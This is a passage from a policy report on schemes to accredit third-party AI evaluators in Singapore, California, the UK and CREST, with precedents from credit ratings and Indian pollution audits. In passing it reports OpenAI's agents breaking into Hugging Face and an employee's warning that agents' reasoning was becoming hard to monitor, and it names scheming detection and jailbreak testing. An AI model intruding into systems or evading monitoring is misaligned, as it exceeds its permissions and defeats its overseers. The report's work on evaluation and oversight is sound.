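Singapore's AI Tester Accreditation Programme, which opened on 14 October 2026, is the closest thing yet to a trusted-vendor scheme based on outside checks. The AI Verify Foundation, a non-profit subsidiary of the government's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), runs the programme and is separate from the Singapore AI Safety Institute. The first five accredited firms are AIDX Tech, Knovel Engineering, PwC Singapore, Resaro and Vulcan, as CNA reported in *Singapore forms task force to strengthen defences against AI-enabled cyber threats*.

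The criteria below come from *AI Tester Accreditation Programme*, a page the AI Verify Foundation published before the launch. The last column is an assessment of how informative each criterion is about the quality of a firm's testing.

| What the foundation examines | What it wants to establish | What this says about the quality of testing |
|---|---|---|
| Testing service | That the firm can deliver the specific tests it claims to offer, judged against published guidelines | A good deal, depending on how hard the assessors look |
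| Good standing | A relevant track record and a commitment to business activity in Singapore | Something, from the track record; nothing, from the location |
| Finances | That the firm is financially sustainable | Very little, though it protects a client from a collapse halfway through |
| Operations | Readiness and capacity | Something, since an overstretched team cuts corners |
| Business scope | That the firm's stated business matches its actual capabilities | A good deal, because it tests the firm's own description of itself |

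The guidelines include IMDA's starter kit for testing applications built on large language models. The kit sets out five main risks, the tests to run for each and how to interpret the results, according to The Straits Times' *New Singapore scheme to certify firms that test and jailbreak AI systems* (2026). An assessor can therefore check whether a firm tests for all the risks it claims to cover and whether its conclusions follow from its results. The published criteria do not mention watching a firm at work, so the assessment may rely mostly on documents and past projects.

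Alex Leung, Vulcan's co-founder, told The Straits Times that many testers may simply run open-source benchmarks or generic jailbreak prompts (standard tricks for getting past a model's safeguards) against a client's system. He called this a useful start but "not enough", because proper tests have to fit the system's tools, data and likely attackers. A firm that runs only generic tests could truthfully declare that it tests AI for safety, and might see nothing wrong with its methods. Leung had a commercial interest in making this criticism, as Vulcan was hoping to be accredited, but the fault he described is easy to check for, and a good assessor should catch it.

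The business-presence condition is harder to justify as a measure of quality. Suppose 100 evaluators apply, 60 of them competent, and the scheme admits 54 competent evaluators and eight incompetent ones. If a location rule then excludes half of each group, 27 competent evaluators and four incompetent ones remain. The competent share is still about 87%, but buyers have half as many firms to choose from. A foreign specialist that works mainly for American developers might not apply at all. The condition makes more sense as part of the programme's other aim, to build up an assurance industry that serves businesses in Singapore.

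The foundation charges no application or accreditation fees, to keep the barrier to entry low. Accreditation lasts 12 months, after which a firm has to apply for renewal and show that it is still competent under the current criteria.

The foundation acknowledges that accreditation covers a specific, documented scope and does not guarantee that any AI system is safe. That scope excludes risks that emerge later, changes to a system after testing, differences in how a client deploys it, and problems caused by connecting it to other software. The client remains responsible for deciding which risks to accept. Some of these warnings concern a firm's tests rather than the firm itself, but a buyer needs both kinds, because even good testing by an accredited firm may no longer apply once the owner changes the system.

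All five firms were among seven that The Straits Times named in May as having expressed early interest. The other two, Advai and Ernst & Young, are not in the first group, but they may not have applied or may still be going through the process. Reports of the launch do not give the number of applicants the foundation refused, so it is hard to tell how demanding the assessment was.

The programme weakens the claim that accreditation must take years to start. Singapore announced it in May 2026 and named the first accredited firms five months later. But the programme built on the Global AI Assurance Sandbox, a trial scheme that began in February 2025 and had tested 30 AI applications from 14 sectors, according to GovInsider's *Singapore to certify private sector AI testing firms* (2026). Counting from the sandbox's launch, the first accreditations took 20 months.

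The programme's scope is also easier than the one frontier evaluators would need. It covers firms that test generative AI applications, such as a bank's chatbot, and the client who owns the application can usually describe what it should and should not do. An evaluator testing whether an unreleased model could help someone make a pathogen has no such description to work from, and the Singapore accreditation does not show whether the evaluator can do that job.

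### California's voluntary tier

California's SB 813 is aimed more directly at evaluators of model risk. Under the law, the Government Operations Agency will designate independent verification organisations (IVOs). The enacted text, Chapter 179 of the Statutes of 2026, appears in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026). An earlier version would have created a state commission to write safety standards for AI systems, but the final law does not, so descriptions of the bill that mention a commission are out of date.

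An applicant must submit four things:

- its qualifications, as evidence of competence;
- enough information for the agency to judge it against the published criteria;
- the benchmarks, technologies, metrics and methods it proposes to use;
- any documents the agency needs to verify the application.

The last of these separates the scheme from the AB 1405 registry, which has no entry test. If the agency uses the documents, a buyer could reasonably infer more from an IVO designation than from a registration number.

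The agency must write the criteria, but the law sets a minimum list of matters to consider. An IVO should be able to assess an AI system's risks and identify the metrics and methods behind its assessment. It should have staff or outside experts with enough technical skill. The criteria must also cover how it manages conflicts of interest. The company under assessment may pay it at reasonable market rates, but no payment may depend on the result. An IVO must not depend on that company for its operations or management, and the company must not control its conclusions. The list leaves open how much of an IVO's income may come from one client.

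The agency must also write procedures for suspending or ending a designation. These must take account of failure to follow appropriate standards, material misrepresentations, conflicts that impair independence, poor records, lapses in cybersecurity, and conduct that casts reasonable doubt on an IVO's integrity, objectivity or competence. Including competence is important because it lets the agency act against an honest evaluator that does poor work. Including cybersecurity is also sensible, since an evaluator may hold confidential details of a model that criminals or foreign governments would like to steal.

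The law is weaker on surveillance. Each IVO must send the agency and the legislature an annual report on its standards and methods and any relevant changes to its governance, its funding or the information in its application. The first report is not due until at least 12 months after designation. Because the IVO writes the report itself, much of the follow-up amounts to self-declaration. The law does not require repeat visits or observed tests, and it sets no expiry date for a designation, whereas a Singapore accreditation lapses after a year. The agency could add such checks when it writes its procedures.

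SB 813 gives the agency until 1 January 2028 to publish its application requirements, procedures and criteria. On 18 September 2026, Governor Gavin Newsom moved that deadline up to 1 May 2027 through the State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026). Both deadlines cover only the rules. The law sets no date for the first designation, so a buyer could still find an empty list in the summer of 2027. The order also moved up some work on the AB 1405 registry, which may therefore open before its statutory date of January 2029.

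Under SB 813, no developer has to engage an IVO or undergo a covered audit to operate in California. Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors* contrasts this voluntary tier with the mandatory registration in AB 1405. SB 813 does offer a modest incentive. If someone sues over harm caused by an AI system, the fact that an audit followed a standard identified under the law is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case, so a developer can present the audit in court but can't use it as a complete defence.

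That incentive applies to audits that follow an identified standard, and the clause does not require an IVO to carry them out. A developer might get much the same benefit from a registered auditor without IVO designation. Good evaluators may then wonder whether a demanding application is worth the trouble.

### The November recommendations

The executive order also asked for recommendations on stronger laws, including whether large frontier developers should have IVOs based in their laboratories. The Government Operations Agency developed the resulting report, published on 18 November 2026, in consultation with the state's Office of Emergency Services and four experts (Jason Goldman, Gillian Hadfield, Alondra Nelson and Rob Reich), according to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). The report proposes that the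 state set baseline standards for all AI companies and require independent testing and verification throughout the training, development and deployment of models.

The largest change for evaluators would be licensing. CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* reported that the state would license IVOs and could revoke the licence of one that lost its independence or technical expertise. The report also suggests that the state consider assigning evaluations to auditors itself, so that developers no longer hire their own, and add a surcharge to audit fees to fund a public computing service. The legislature would have to turn these recommendations into law.

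Together they would turn California's voluntary mark of expertise into something close to a requirement for doing the work. The quality of the initial check on evaluators would then matter much more. Under the present law, a developer that distrusts the state's judgement can hire an evaluator without a designation. If the law required developers to use licensed IVOs, an assessor's mistake could shut a good evaluator out of that work or give a poor one access to every frontier laboratory in the state. The agency has not yet published its criteria for the voluntary designation.

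### Accreditation without an agreed method

Because evaluation methods are immature, critics can object that accreditation implies a consensus that doesn't exist and may make one disputed approach look official. *Trusted AI assurance roadmap outlines three quality assurance models*, from ICAEW, the professional body for chartered accountants, describes how Britain's UKAS might assess AI assurance firms for competence, impartiality and consistency. It identifies the main drawback as reliance on global technical standards, some of which are still being developed. Singapore is accrediting testers while it helps to write the common methods. Enterprise Singapore's *Singapore champions new global AI testing standardisation efforts* describes a proposal for an international standard, ISO/IEC 42119-8, on benchmarking and red-teaming for generative AI.

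Defenders of accreditation can reply that the approval may be narrow and brief. IMDA's chief executive, Ng Cher Pong, said at the launch that accreditation "is not intended to suggest that one firm can test everything", as CNA reported. Each firm is recognised only for the kinds of testing it has demonstrated. The 12-month limit lets the foundation change its criteria as methods improve. For example, IMDA released a new guide to testing AI agents on the day of the launch. Under the guide, testers should examine the tools an agent used and the permissions it had, as well as the final result, according to The Straits Times' *Singapore launches new tool kit to help firms test AI agents*. The first five firms probably did not have to meet the new guide, but the foundation could add it to the criteria when they renew.

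Experts can also recognise a bad method without agreeing on the best one. People who argue about how to detect scheming can still agree that three attempts are too few, or that a test is worthless if the model saw the answers in training. An accreditor that excluded only careless evaluators would make its list more reliable, even if it couldn't rank the rest. It also doesn't have to prescribe methods. Brundage and colleagues want audits to follow a standard process in which auditors choose the specific methods.

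The reply is convincing for work with established methods. CREST can assess security testing of AI because it has accredited cybersecurity firms for years and can build on its requirements for penetration testing. The reply is less convincing for detecting scheming, where an assessor may know less than the applicant. Annual renewal does not solve that problem, and it takes a small team away from testing every year. If the accreditor leaves such work out of its scopes, specialists like Apollo Research will be unable to seek accreditation in their main field, while a consultancy accredited to test chatbots can advertise itself as an accredited AI tester. The scheme could reduce the resulting confusion by printing each firm's scope beside its name and listing the fields in which it has not accredited anyone.

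## The case for declarations first and verification later

Only some kinds of AI testing are ready for an outside check, so a scheme could accept declarations from everyone now and add checks as methods and standards mature. Supporters of this staged approach can accept most of the case for accreditation but object to the timing. In a young market, they would start with a voluntary code and let the accreditor learn its job before anyone's livelihood depended on accreditation.

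### What an early check could cost

In the invented pool of 100 applicants, 60 of them competent, a good check produced a list that was about 87% competent. If the accreditor starts before it has sound criteria, it might admit only 70% of the competent applicants and half of the others. Its list would then have 42 competent evaluators and 20 incompetent ones, or about 68% competent. That is still a little better than the 60% on a list of everyone who signed a declaration. But 18 competent evaluators would be missing, and 20 incompetent ones could say that an official body had examined them and found them competent.

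The first stage can also help improve the criteria. SecureBio disclosed how little time it got with Astra, which is evidence of the access evaluators really get. A hundred such disclosures would show which promises evaluators can keep and which depend on the developer. They would show much less about evaluators' skill, so unless someone also runs trial assessments during the first stage, the accreditor will enter the second hardly better at judging an evaluator's work.

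### The UK's roadmap

The fullest official version of this position is the UK government's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025), which the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) published on 3 September 2025. It covers "AI assurance", a wider field than the testing of frontier models, which also includes work such as checking a recruitment tool for bias. The government found the quality of the services on sale "currently unclear". It compared three routes to improving it:

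- professional certification or registration, which vouches for individual people;
- process certification, which puts a quality mark on a procedure, such as a method of testing for bias;
- accreditation, which vouches for the firm.

Process certification would tell customers what to expect, and because it rests on global standards, it could help British firms sell abroad. The UK government objected that it can be slow and expensive. A 2021 survey cited by the government found that approval under the Common Criteria, an international scheme for certifying the security of IT products, took six months to a year on average, and that the cost kept many firms out. The government also objected that assurance firms combine procedures differently for each client, so certifying one procedure covers only part of the job, and that a certificate fixes a method while best practice is still changing.

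The government thought that firms offered too many different services for one set of accreditation requirements to fit them all. At most, it thought accredited bodies could soon certify a firm's management system, meaning how the firm organises its work to deliver a consistent service. Standards for anything more specific were few and narrow. The government concluded that the market was "not yet mature enough" to get the full benefit of either route.

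It preferred professional certification for the near term, partly because demand was growing. BCS, the chartered institute for IT, had already called for a register. Firms could show buyers that they employed qualified people, and recruits would have a recognised way into the field. Skills may also outlast methods, because a tester who understands statistics and machine learning stays useful after a particular benchmark becomes obsolete.

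But the government thought that even a regulated body and a professional standard might be premature. It proposed a consortium that would spend its first year on a voluntary code of ethics, a skills framework, and a map of the information that assurance providers need from their clients. The consortium would work towards certification or registration only after that, perhaps starting with AI auditing, which the government considered relatively mature.

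This reasoning is strong on process certification but weaker on accrediting firms. An accreditor that approves firms for narrow scopes, as Singapore's does, doesn't need one set of requirements for the whole field. Singapore named its first firms 13 months after the roadmap came out, which doesn't prove that Britain could have done the same but suggests that "the market" is too broad to call mature or immature. The preference for certifying people also leaves a gap for a trusted-vendor scheme, which lists organisations, because a tester's qualifications can't make up for a contract that lets the developer edit her report.

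*Going pro?* (Groves, Winecoff and Bogen, 2025), a study based on interviews with 15 professionals and experts in AI assurance and related fields, provides some independent support for caution. The interviewees broadly agreed that practitioners need technical knowledge, legal fluency and experience of risk management, but disagreed about how far each should apply in practice and who should do the accrediting. The sample is small, but disagreements like these would make an assessor's decisions look arbitrary. Groves and colleagues recommend certifying people in modular "tracks", so that specialists can qualify in their own field. Tracks would also suit a staged scheme for firms, because the accreditor could start checking one field before the others are ready.

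### No code of ethics yet

The consortium launched in June 2026, nine months after the roadmap. BCS leads it, and the other members include the national standards body, the national measurement laboratory and the Ada Lovelace Institute, where Groves works. The first-year plan in BCS's *AI assurance leading a new profession responsibly* includes the code of ethics and a registration process. BCS calls a professional register "a likely mechanism" for showing that someone follows the code. One of the consortium's five workstreams has yet to settle whether the profession should eventually use certification or registration.

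The consortium does not appear to have published the code in the 15 months after the roadmap, so British assurance providers that wanted to make the voluntary declaration had nothing to sign. techUK, the trade association that leads the consortium's industry advisory group, described work on the code, the skills framework and the information map as "underway" in *One year on* (2026), the programme for a September event. At the start of December, techUK's *AI Assurance in Critical National Infrastructure* reported good progress on the roadmap but mentioned no finished code. The consortium isn't late by its own timetable, which gives it until about June 2027 to complete its first year.

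Other parts of the plan have progressed. The measurement laboratory has opened a Centre for AI Measurement, and techUK argues that without common benchmarks and metrics, buyers can't easily verify providers' claims or compare them. Any later check on evaluators would need the same benchmarks and metrics. In October 2026 the British Standards Institution (BSI), a consortium member, launched three AI assessment schemes, including one that tests whether applications built on large language models perform as intended, according to Biometric Update's *BSI launches AI assurance schemes spanning biometrics, LLMs and risk management*. These schemes assess products, so they provide no direct evidence about evaluators, but they do suggest that the September 2025 judgement is worth reviewing, and the roadmap set no date for a review.

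It also didn't say what evidence would show that the market had matured. Andy Burnham became prime minister on 20 July 2026 and dissolved DSIT, the department that wrote it, as The Straits Times' *Burnham picks Narayan as first British AI minister to attend Cabinet* reported. AI strategy and the AI Security Institute moved to the Cabinet Office, according to the Institute of Directors' *After DSIT where does UK tech policy go from here*. Kanishka Narayan, who had announced the consortium, remained AI minister and now attends Cabinet, so the plan may well have kept its political support. But anyone counting on outside checks to follow the voluntary code now depends on a different department, which has no deadline for introducing them.

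O'Sullivan (2026), in *AI industry needs to 'professionalise'*, reported a speech by Emma Logan, the deputy president of BCS, who called assurance "still an emerging field" and said that organisations were "becoming desperate" for it. The field's immaturity is a reason to delay checks, but buyers may not wait for them. The delay is a worry because desperate buyers will rely on whatever label they can find.

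### CREST's three steps in 2026

CREST, the cybersecurity body that accredits firms to test AI systems, moved from promises to checks much faster. In June 2026 it launched an AI Charter and a set of AI principles. More than 100 organisations, representing over 10% of its membership, were founding signatories, according to Compare the Cloud's *CREST introduces first independent AI standards for accredited cybersecurity providers*. On 28 July it opened applications for its first AI accreditation, which Simpson (2026), writing for CREST, presented as a move from voluntary commitments to independent assessment. CREST announced the first ten accredited firms in September.

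Those ten firms hold an accreditation for using AI in penetration testing. A separate accreditation, for testing AI systems, came in August.

| Step | What it covers | How a firm qualifies | Take-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Charter (June) | Responsible use of AI in cybersecurity services | It signs a public commitment | More than 100 founding signatories |
| AI-enabled penetration testing (July) | How a firm uses AI as a tool when it tries to break into a client's systems | It passes CREST's assessment | Ten firms by September |
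| Security Testing of AI (August) | Whether a firm can test systems built on generative AI, including their data sources, memory, tools and links to other software | It passes CREST's assessment, and holds or applies for the general penetration-testing accreditation | September's announcement named no firms |

A firm with the July accreditation has satisfied CREST that it governs its own use of AI properly. Such a firm might use AI to scan networks or draft reports without ever having tested a chatbot. A firm that is excellent at testing chatbots might not use AI in its work. Only the August accreditation gives a buyer much evidence of a firm's ability to evaluate AI, but a firm with either could advertise itself as "CREST-accredited for AI".

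More than 100 organisations signed the charter, and by the day applications opened, over 50 members had started the July process, according to Simpson. Professional Security lists ten firms that had passed by September, including Closed Door Security, ImmuniWeb and Packetlabs. A buyer in September who treated signing the charter as equal to accreditation would have trusted at least 90 organisations that CREST had not yet assessed on this work.

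Those organisations would not necessarily fail. They had about two months to apply and be assessed, so many may still have been in the queue, and some may not do penetration testing. CREST also opened the accreditation to firms outside its membership, so some of the ten may never have signed the charter. Reports of the announcement, like those from Singapore, don't give the number of refusals. A count taken a year later would be more useful, especially a count of signatories that use AI in penetration testing and have never applied.

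CREST's experience is also weaker support for a staged scheme than it first appears. The July standards followed the charter by less than two months, too soon for CREST to have learned much from how signatories behaved. CREST could move quickly because it already ran an accreditation business. It had a working group to draft the requirements, an assessment process to add them to, and a complaints and discipline process that a breach can trigger, as Compare the Cloud noted. An AI safety institute starting a list from nothing would have none of these. The charter may have served mainly to gather support for standards CREST could have written anyway.

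### Why the second stage might never come

Suppose a list of self-declared evaluators has existed for two years and its publisher proposes an outside check. The weak evaluators on the list oppose it because they might fail. A strong evaluator would pass, but might have to spend £30,000 on fees and staff time for a status that its clients think it already has. It gains only if verified status earns it more than £30,000 in extra profit, which won't happen if buyers are content with the existing list. So members have less reason to support verification as buyers come to trust the list more.

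Firms won't necessarily resist verification, because strong firms lose work to weak ones that make the same claims. Tim Reed of Sentrium Security, a CREST member that intends to seek accreditation, said the new standards would "reward credible providers", as Tarre reported. Pressure from clients also helps. In CREST's research, 85% of respondents expected clients to demand more transparency about the use of AI in cybersecurity work, according to Simpson. An evaluator of frontier models has fewer clients, and a developer that wants a clean result may not press for a stricter check. The pressure there would have to come from a government or the developer's own customers.

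Early declarants can also gain a lead they haven't earned. An evaluator that signs in the first month appears on an official list while its future competitors are still hiring. It wins contracts partly because of the listing, and by the time an assessor checks it, it can show three years of clients. Singapore's accreditation criteria include a relevant track record, and other accreditors would probably look at one too. The unverified listing has helped produce the evidence that the evaluator uses to get verified. That evidence still has some value, since the evaluator may have become good at the work by doing it, but a better evaluator that started later didn't have the same chance to build a track record.

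Joining early can also give firms influence over the rules. Simpson wrote that firms in CREST's first group of accredited providers could "help shape the future evolution of AI assurance". Those firms at least have to pass an assessment. If a scheme made the same offer to everyone who signed its first declaration, unchecked evaluators would help write the requirements they would later be assessed against.

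### Fixing the later stages in advance

Most of the safeguards against these problems have to be in place before the first evaluator signs, while there are no members to object.

An expiry date is the simplest way to keep declarations from becoming permanent. Each declaration could lapse after 18 months and not be renewable in any field where the scheme had begun to offer a check. Evaluators that dislike checks would then have less reason to delay them, because an evaluator that put off its own assessment would lose its place. Officials can still postpone dates. The European Union moved its deadline for certain high-risk AI systems, including some biometric ones, from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, as Biometric Update reported. A scheme's founding rules could allow only one extension and require the publisher to give its reasons in public.

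The scheme also needs a published trigger that obliges it to start checking. The trigger should be a test of whether the accreditor is ready, rather than a condition like "when standards mature", because someone can always say that they haven't. For example, two teams of assessors could separately examine the same ten volunteers from the declared list. If the teams agreed on at least nine, the scheme would open accreditation in that field within six months. If they agreed on only six, that would be good evidence that the accreditor's criteria were still too vague. Agreement alone wouldn't prove that the teams were right, so some of the volunteers should also take a proficiency test.

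A formal standard is a weaker trigger, partly because the evaluators may sit on the committee that writes it. A standard can also exist without anyone checking that firms follow it. In 2024, DSIT's *Call for Views on the Cyber Security of AI* proposed a voluntary code for securing AI systems, which the government would then take to a global standards body. By the time of the roadmap, an AI cybersecurity standard led by the UK government was available, but the government noted that many AI standards were new and not yet widely adopted, and that there were few efforts to certify assurance processes.

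Evaluators could agree to later verification when they first declare. The form would say that the evaluator accepts an assessment once assessments open in its field, and leaves the list if it refuses. A public-sector scheme in Wales started without such a clause. More than 1,000 organisations have signed its accord on sharing personal information, and a stricter code of conduct with continuing monitoring followed in 2026, according to *WASPI UK GDPR Code of Conduct for Information Sharing Protocols published*, from the ICO, the UK's data protection regulator. Organisations have to apply separately to join the code, so signing the accord doesn't commit them to monitoring. The scheme's managers were also still working to establish the independent body that would do the monitoring.

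Finally, the two statuses should look different wherever buyers see them. One entry might read "Declared in March 2027; not checked", and another "Assessed for tests of biological risk in March 2027; expires March 2028". These words have to be part of the mark itself, because otherwise evaluators could leave them out, just as auditors can advertise California's registration numbers without the disclaimer. BSI has to make a similar distinction for its assessment of biometric systems, which it is running as a pilot while it seeks official status under the EU's AI Act. Until it gets that status, the service only helps clients prepare for formal certification, as Biometric Update explained.

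Separate labels matter most in fields where the trigger for verification may not come for years. If assessors can't agree on who is good at detecting scheming, for example, the scheme should keep evaluators in that field under "declared" and state that it has no way to verify them. These evaluators could still renew under the expiry rule, since there would be no assessment for them to avoid.

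## The case that payment and choice of evaluator matter more than status

The company under test usually chooses the evaluator, grants it access and, in commercial work, pays it, whether the evaluator is listed as declared or assessed. Some critics think this relationship matters more than the evaluator's listed status. They believe that even a highly competent evaluator will be lenient with a client it wants to work for again, and that accreditation does not change this.

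Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan has heard from evaluators who feel this pressure and take care not to lose their access. She responded by asking what they were "avoiding saying in order to continue to gain access and contracts", Jefferson Public Radio reported. Her account is second-hand, and she named no evaluator and no withheld finding. It is fair evidence that some evaluators feel the pressure, but it can't show how often they give in.

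### Scholl's objection to licensed auditors

In *Don't let independent AI audits provide a false sense of safety*, Keller Scholl, an independent policy analyst, makes the fullest argument against relying on official status. Scholl criticises a plan from Fathom, an AI policy non-profit. Under the plan, the government would license independent verification organisations (IVOs) and set safety standards defined by outcomes. Developers that chose to join would get partial protection from liability if an IVO certified them. An IVO that failed to ensure the standards were met could lose its licence. IVOs would compete for clients, which is supposed to encourage them to find better ways of measuring safety.

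Scholl expects IVOs to compete on speed and cost. If two IVOs meet the government's minimum, a developer in a hurry will hire the faster and cheaper one. An IVO that spends an extra month looking for problems will lose clients to one that doesn't. In other trades, customers push for stricter standards. People who buy a building don't want it to burn down, so they support strict fire codes even though builders would rather save the money. Scholl doubts that buyers of AI would reliably do the same, because some would see a lightly checked model as more useful, and much of the harm could fall on other people.

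The threat of losing a licence is meant to counter this, but it may come too late. A lost contract hurts an IVO immediately, whereas a missed danger might take years to emerge. Scholl also doubts that the penalties would be large enough. The accountants of FTX, a failed cryptocurrency exchange, faced a fine of $745,000, and governments have avoided destroying big accounting firms because so few are left. Arthur Andersen did lose its clients, but only after the collapse of Enron, whose accounts it had audited.

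Fathom's chief executive, Andrew Freedman, shares this worry. He said in CNBC's *AI's quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) that without government oversight, evaluators could come to depend on the large laboratories for revenue and "start rubber-stamping stuff". He and Scholl disagree about whether a licence would prevent this.

Scholl's argument assumes that developers want lenient evaluators, which isn't always true. After OpenAI's agents broke into the software company Hugging Face in July 2026, it let METR and Redwood Research examine its internal records, and their report revealed the scale of the attack. METR accepted no payment for the work. A developer may need a strict evaluator to restore its credibility after a scandal, but it has less reason to want one before a routine release.

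### The rating agencies before 2008

Scholl's main precedent is the credit-rating agencies, which estimate how likely borrowers are to repay their debts. Before the crash of 1929, investors paid for ratings by subscription. The agencies switched to charging the issuers of the debt in 1970, according to *Wall Street and the Financial Crisis*, a 2011 report by the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations. From 1975, the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) let firms use ratings from "nationally recognized" agencies to meet some of its rules. To decide which agencies qualified, SEC staff looked at whether market participants widely used their ratings and considered them reliable.

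In the years before 2008, banks packaged home loans into securities and paid agencies to rate them. If an analyst thought a package didn't deserve AAA, the top rating, the bank could take it to a more compliant agency, as Scholl describes. The Senate report found that analysts faced threats of dismissal if they lost lucrative business, according to Truthout's *Big Profits Drove Faulty Ratings at Moody's, S&P*. Regulations also increased demand for high ratings by allowing some institutions to hold only highly rated assets. Fathom's plan could create similar demand for certificates, since developers would need one to get the plan's liability protection.

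From July 2007, Moody's and Standard & Poor's, the two largest agencies, cut the vast majority of their AAA ratings on these securities to junk. HousingWire reported that the subcommittee concluded the inaccurate ratings were "a key cause of the financial crisis".

There is also some evidence that payment by issuers itself distorts ratings. Strobl and Xia (2011) compared two agencies' ratings of the same companies, one agency paid by issuers and the other by investors. The ratings differed more where the issuer-paid agency plausibly had more business at stake.

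The credit rating agencies' failure is weaker evidence against accreditation than against payment by the client. The SEC recognised agencies largely for their standing in the market, and the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations found that a statute barred the SEC from overseeing the substance of their rating models. In *Written Statement of Frank L. Raiter*, Raiter (2010), who ran Standard & Poor's mortgage-rating group until 2005, put the SEC's lack of oversight first among the causes of the failure. The subcommittee also blamed inaccurate models and inadequate resources, which a competent assessor might have caught. An accreditor that examined evaluators' methods would do something the SEC never did, but an evaluator that passed might still not use its best methods on a client it was afraid to lose.

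### Pollution audits in Gujarat

The best evidence on that question comes from a two-year experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes the experiment, which the researchers ran with the state's pollution regulator. Since 1996, the state had required plants with high pollution potential to hire an auditor. These private auditors visited each plant for about a day in each of three seasons, measured its pollution, and reported to the plant and the regulator.

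These auditors already had a kind of accreditation. The regulator recertified each four-person team every two years, and the members needed degrees in environmental engineering, chemical engineering, chemistry and biology. A team could audit at most 15 plants a year, and a firm could not audit the same plant for more than three years in a row. Firms that filed inaccurate reports risked decertification. Even so, regulators, auditors and people at the plants all told the researchers that the audits were unreliable. Some said an audit report could cost as little as 10,000 rupees, or about $200, which was less than the cost of taking the readings properly, so some auditors presumably hadn't taken them.

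All 473 eligible plants in two industrial regions entered the experiment. In each region, the researchers randomly chose half the plants for a treatment that changed four things:

- **Choice:** each plant had to use an auditor assigned to it at random.
- **Payment:** auditors received a flat fee from a central pool. The fee was set in advance and covered proper measurement plus a modest profit.
- **Re-checks:** an independent technical agency repeated a random sample of each auditor's readings, at the same places and usually within a couple of weeks. Auditors knew that the chance of a re-check was 20%, but the visits were unannounced.
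- **Reward for accuracy:** at the start of the second year, the researchers told auditors that their pay would depend on how well their readings matched the re-checks.

The other plants kept hiring and paying their own auditors. Near the end of the second year, the same agencies made unannounced visits to a random sample of these control plants, so the researchers could compare reported pollution with actual pollution in both groups.

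In the control group, 29% of audits falsely reported a reading as within the legal limit. Many of the false readings were just below the limit, where they were presumably less likely to attract attention than very low readings or an open violation. The treatment cut false reports of compliance by 23 percentage points, or about 80%. About six months after the last audit, average emissions were also 0.21 standard deviations lower at treatment plants than at control plants. The dirtiest plants made the largest cuts, probably because the regulator reserved its harshest penalties for them.

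Some audit firms worked in both groups with the same certification, but reported more truthfully at plants where the researchers had assigned them. This is the critics' best evidence, because it shows that a firm's honesty can change with the terms of the job without any change in its official status.

The Gujarat experiment introduced four changes as one package, so it can't separate the effects of assignment, central payment, re-checks and the reward for accuracy. Duflo and colleagues have evidence from outside the randomised comparison that the reward helped on its own in the second year, but no similar evidence for the other three changes. The experiment therefore doesn't prove that pooled funding works. The re-checks may have produced most of the effect, and an accreditor could run those as part of its surveillance.

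The changes probably also reinforced each other. In the earlier condition for deterring a lie, $pL > G$, random assignment lowers the gain $G$, because the plant can no longer reward a lenient auditor with another contract. Re-checks raise the chance of detection $p$. A better fee raises the loss $L$, because an auditor has more to lose if the regulator decertifies it. Suppose an auditor faked its readings at ten plants, and each had an independent 20% chance of a re-check. The chance that at least one of the ten got a visit would be

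$$1 - 0.8^{10} \approx 89\%$$

Decertification had been possible since 1996, but it could hardly frighten an auditor whose work nobody checked.

The result may carry over only partly to AI. A second team could measure the same chimney with the same instruments and get a comparable number, but evaluators of frontier models often disagree about what to measure. Paying evaluators from a central pool can also reduce dishonesty, which was the main fault in Gujarat, but it won't help them find a capability they don't know how to draw out.

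### Evaluators that take no money still need access

METR has partly removed payment from its relationship with developers, and it refuses donations even from employees of frontier developers. It announced in August 2026 that it had raised commitments of about $71 million in six months, CNBC reported, compared with contributions of $13.6 million in all of 2024. At least one evaluator can therefore pay its staff without charging developers.

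But METR still needs developers to give it access to unreleased models. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists a dozen partnerships on models from OpenAI or Anthropic between March 2023 and September 2026, and three assessments of DeepSeek and Qwen models with no company involvement. Anyone can download the DeepSeek and Qwen models, so METR didn't need permission. A developer can withhold access to an unreleased model whether or not it pays the evaluator.

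Access also depends on the developer's employees, who know which records exist and can explain them. Around the start of October 2026, OpenAI dismissed safety researchers Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. CNBC reported that Balesni and Korbak said they believed the company had fired them because of how they communicated with outside evaluators.

Korbak had been OpenAI's main technical contact for the Hugging Face investigation. He wrote that the company told him orally that it had fired him over how he communicated with METR, and gave him no details. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he added, in a post quoted in The Indian Express's *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026). He believed the real cause was his warnings that the company was losing the ability to monitor its agents' reasoning. Balesni said OpenAI had accused him of speaking too much to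 outside safety organisations. He denied sharing any of its intellectual property. Wang, by contrast, said OpenAI had fired her for opening an executive's email. She said she still had access to it from earlier work and had been unable to get the IT department to block it.

OpenAI denies that it punished anyone for raising concerns. It told NPR that all three fired employees had broken its rules on sensitive information more than once, and that the violations went beyond their work with an outside evaluator, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026). It also said it agreed with the recommendations in a letter they had published, which urged it to keep working with outside researchers. METR declined to comment. The public evidence doesn't show who is right. Even if OpenAI's account is correct, employees need to know which conversations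 with an evaluator are allowed, because those who are unsure will probably say less.

Balesni and Korbak also feared that OpenAI would use the dismissals as a reason to pull back from METR. That has not happened so far. On 16 November, OpenAI signed agreements with four evaluators (METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire) to work inside the company. Apollo will have a team of six there for four months. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information from its reports, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable.

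Apollo can't publish what it learns from talking to employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may say so. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz welcomed the agreements but argued that they give less than the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had pledged in September. OpenAI chose the four evaluators and can decide whether to invite them back.

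### What the remedies ask of companies

Each of the main proposals removes part of the developer's control over its evaluator, and each needs something from the developer in return.

| Remedy | What companies would have to accept | What it leaves unsolved |
|---|---|---|
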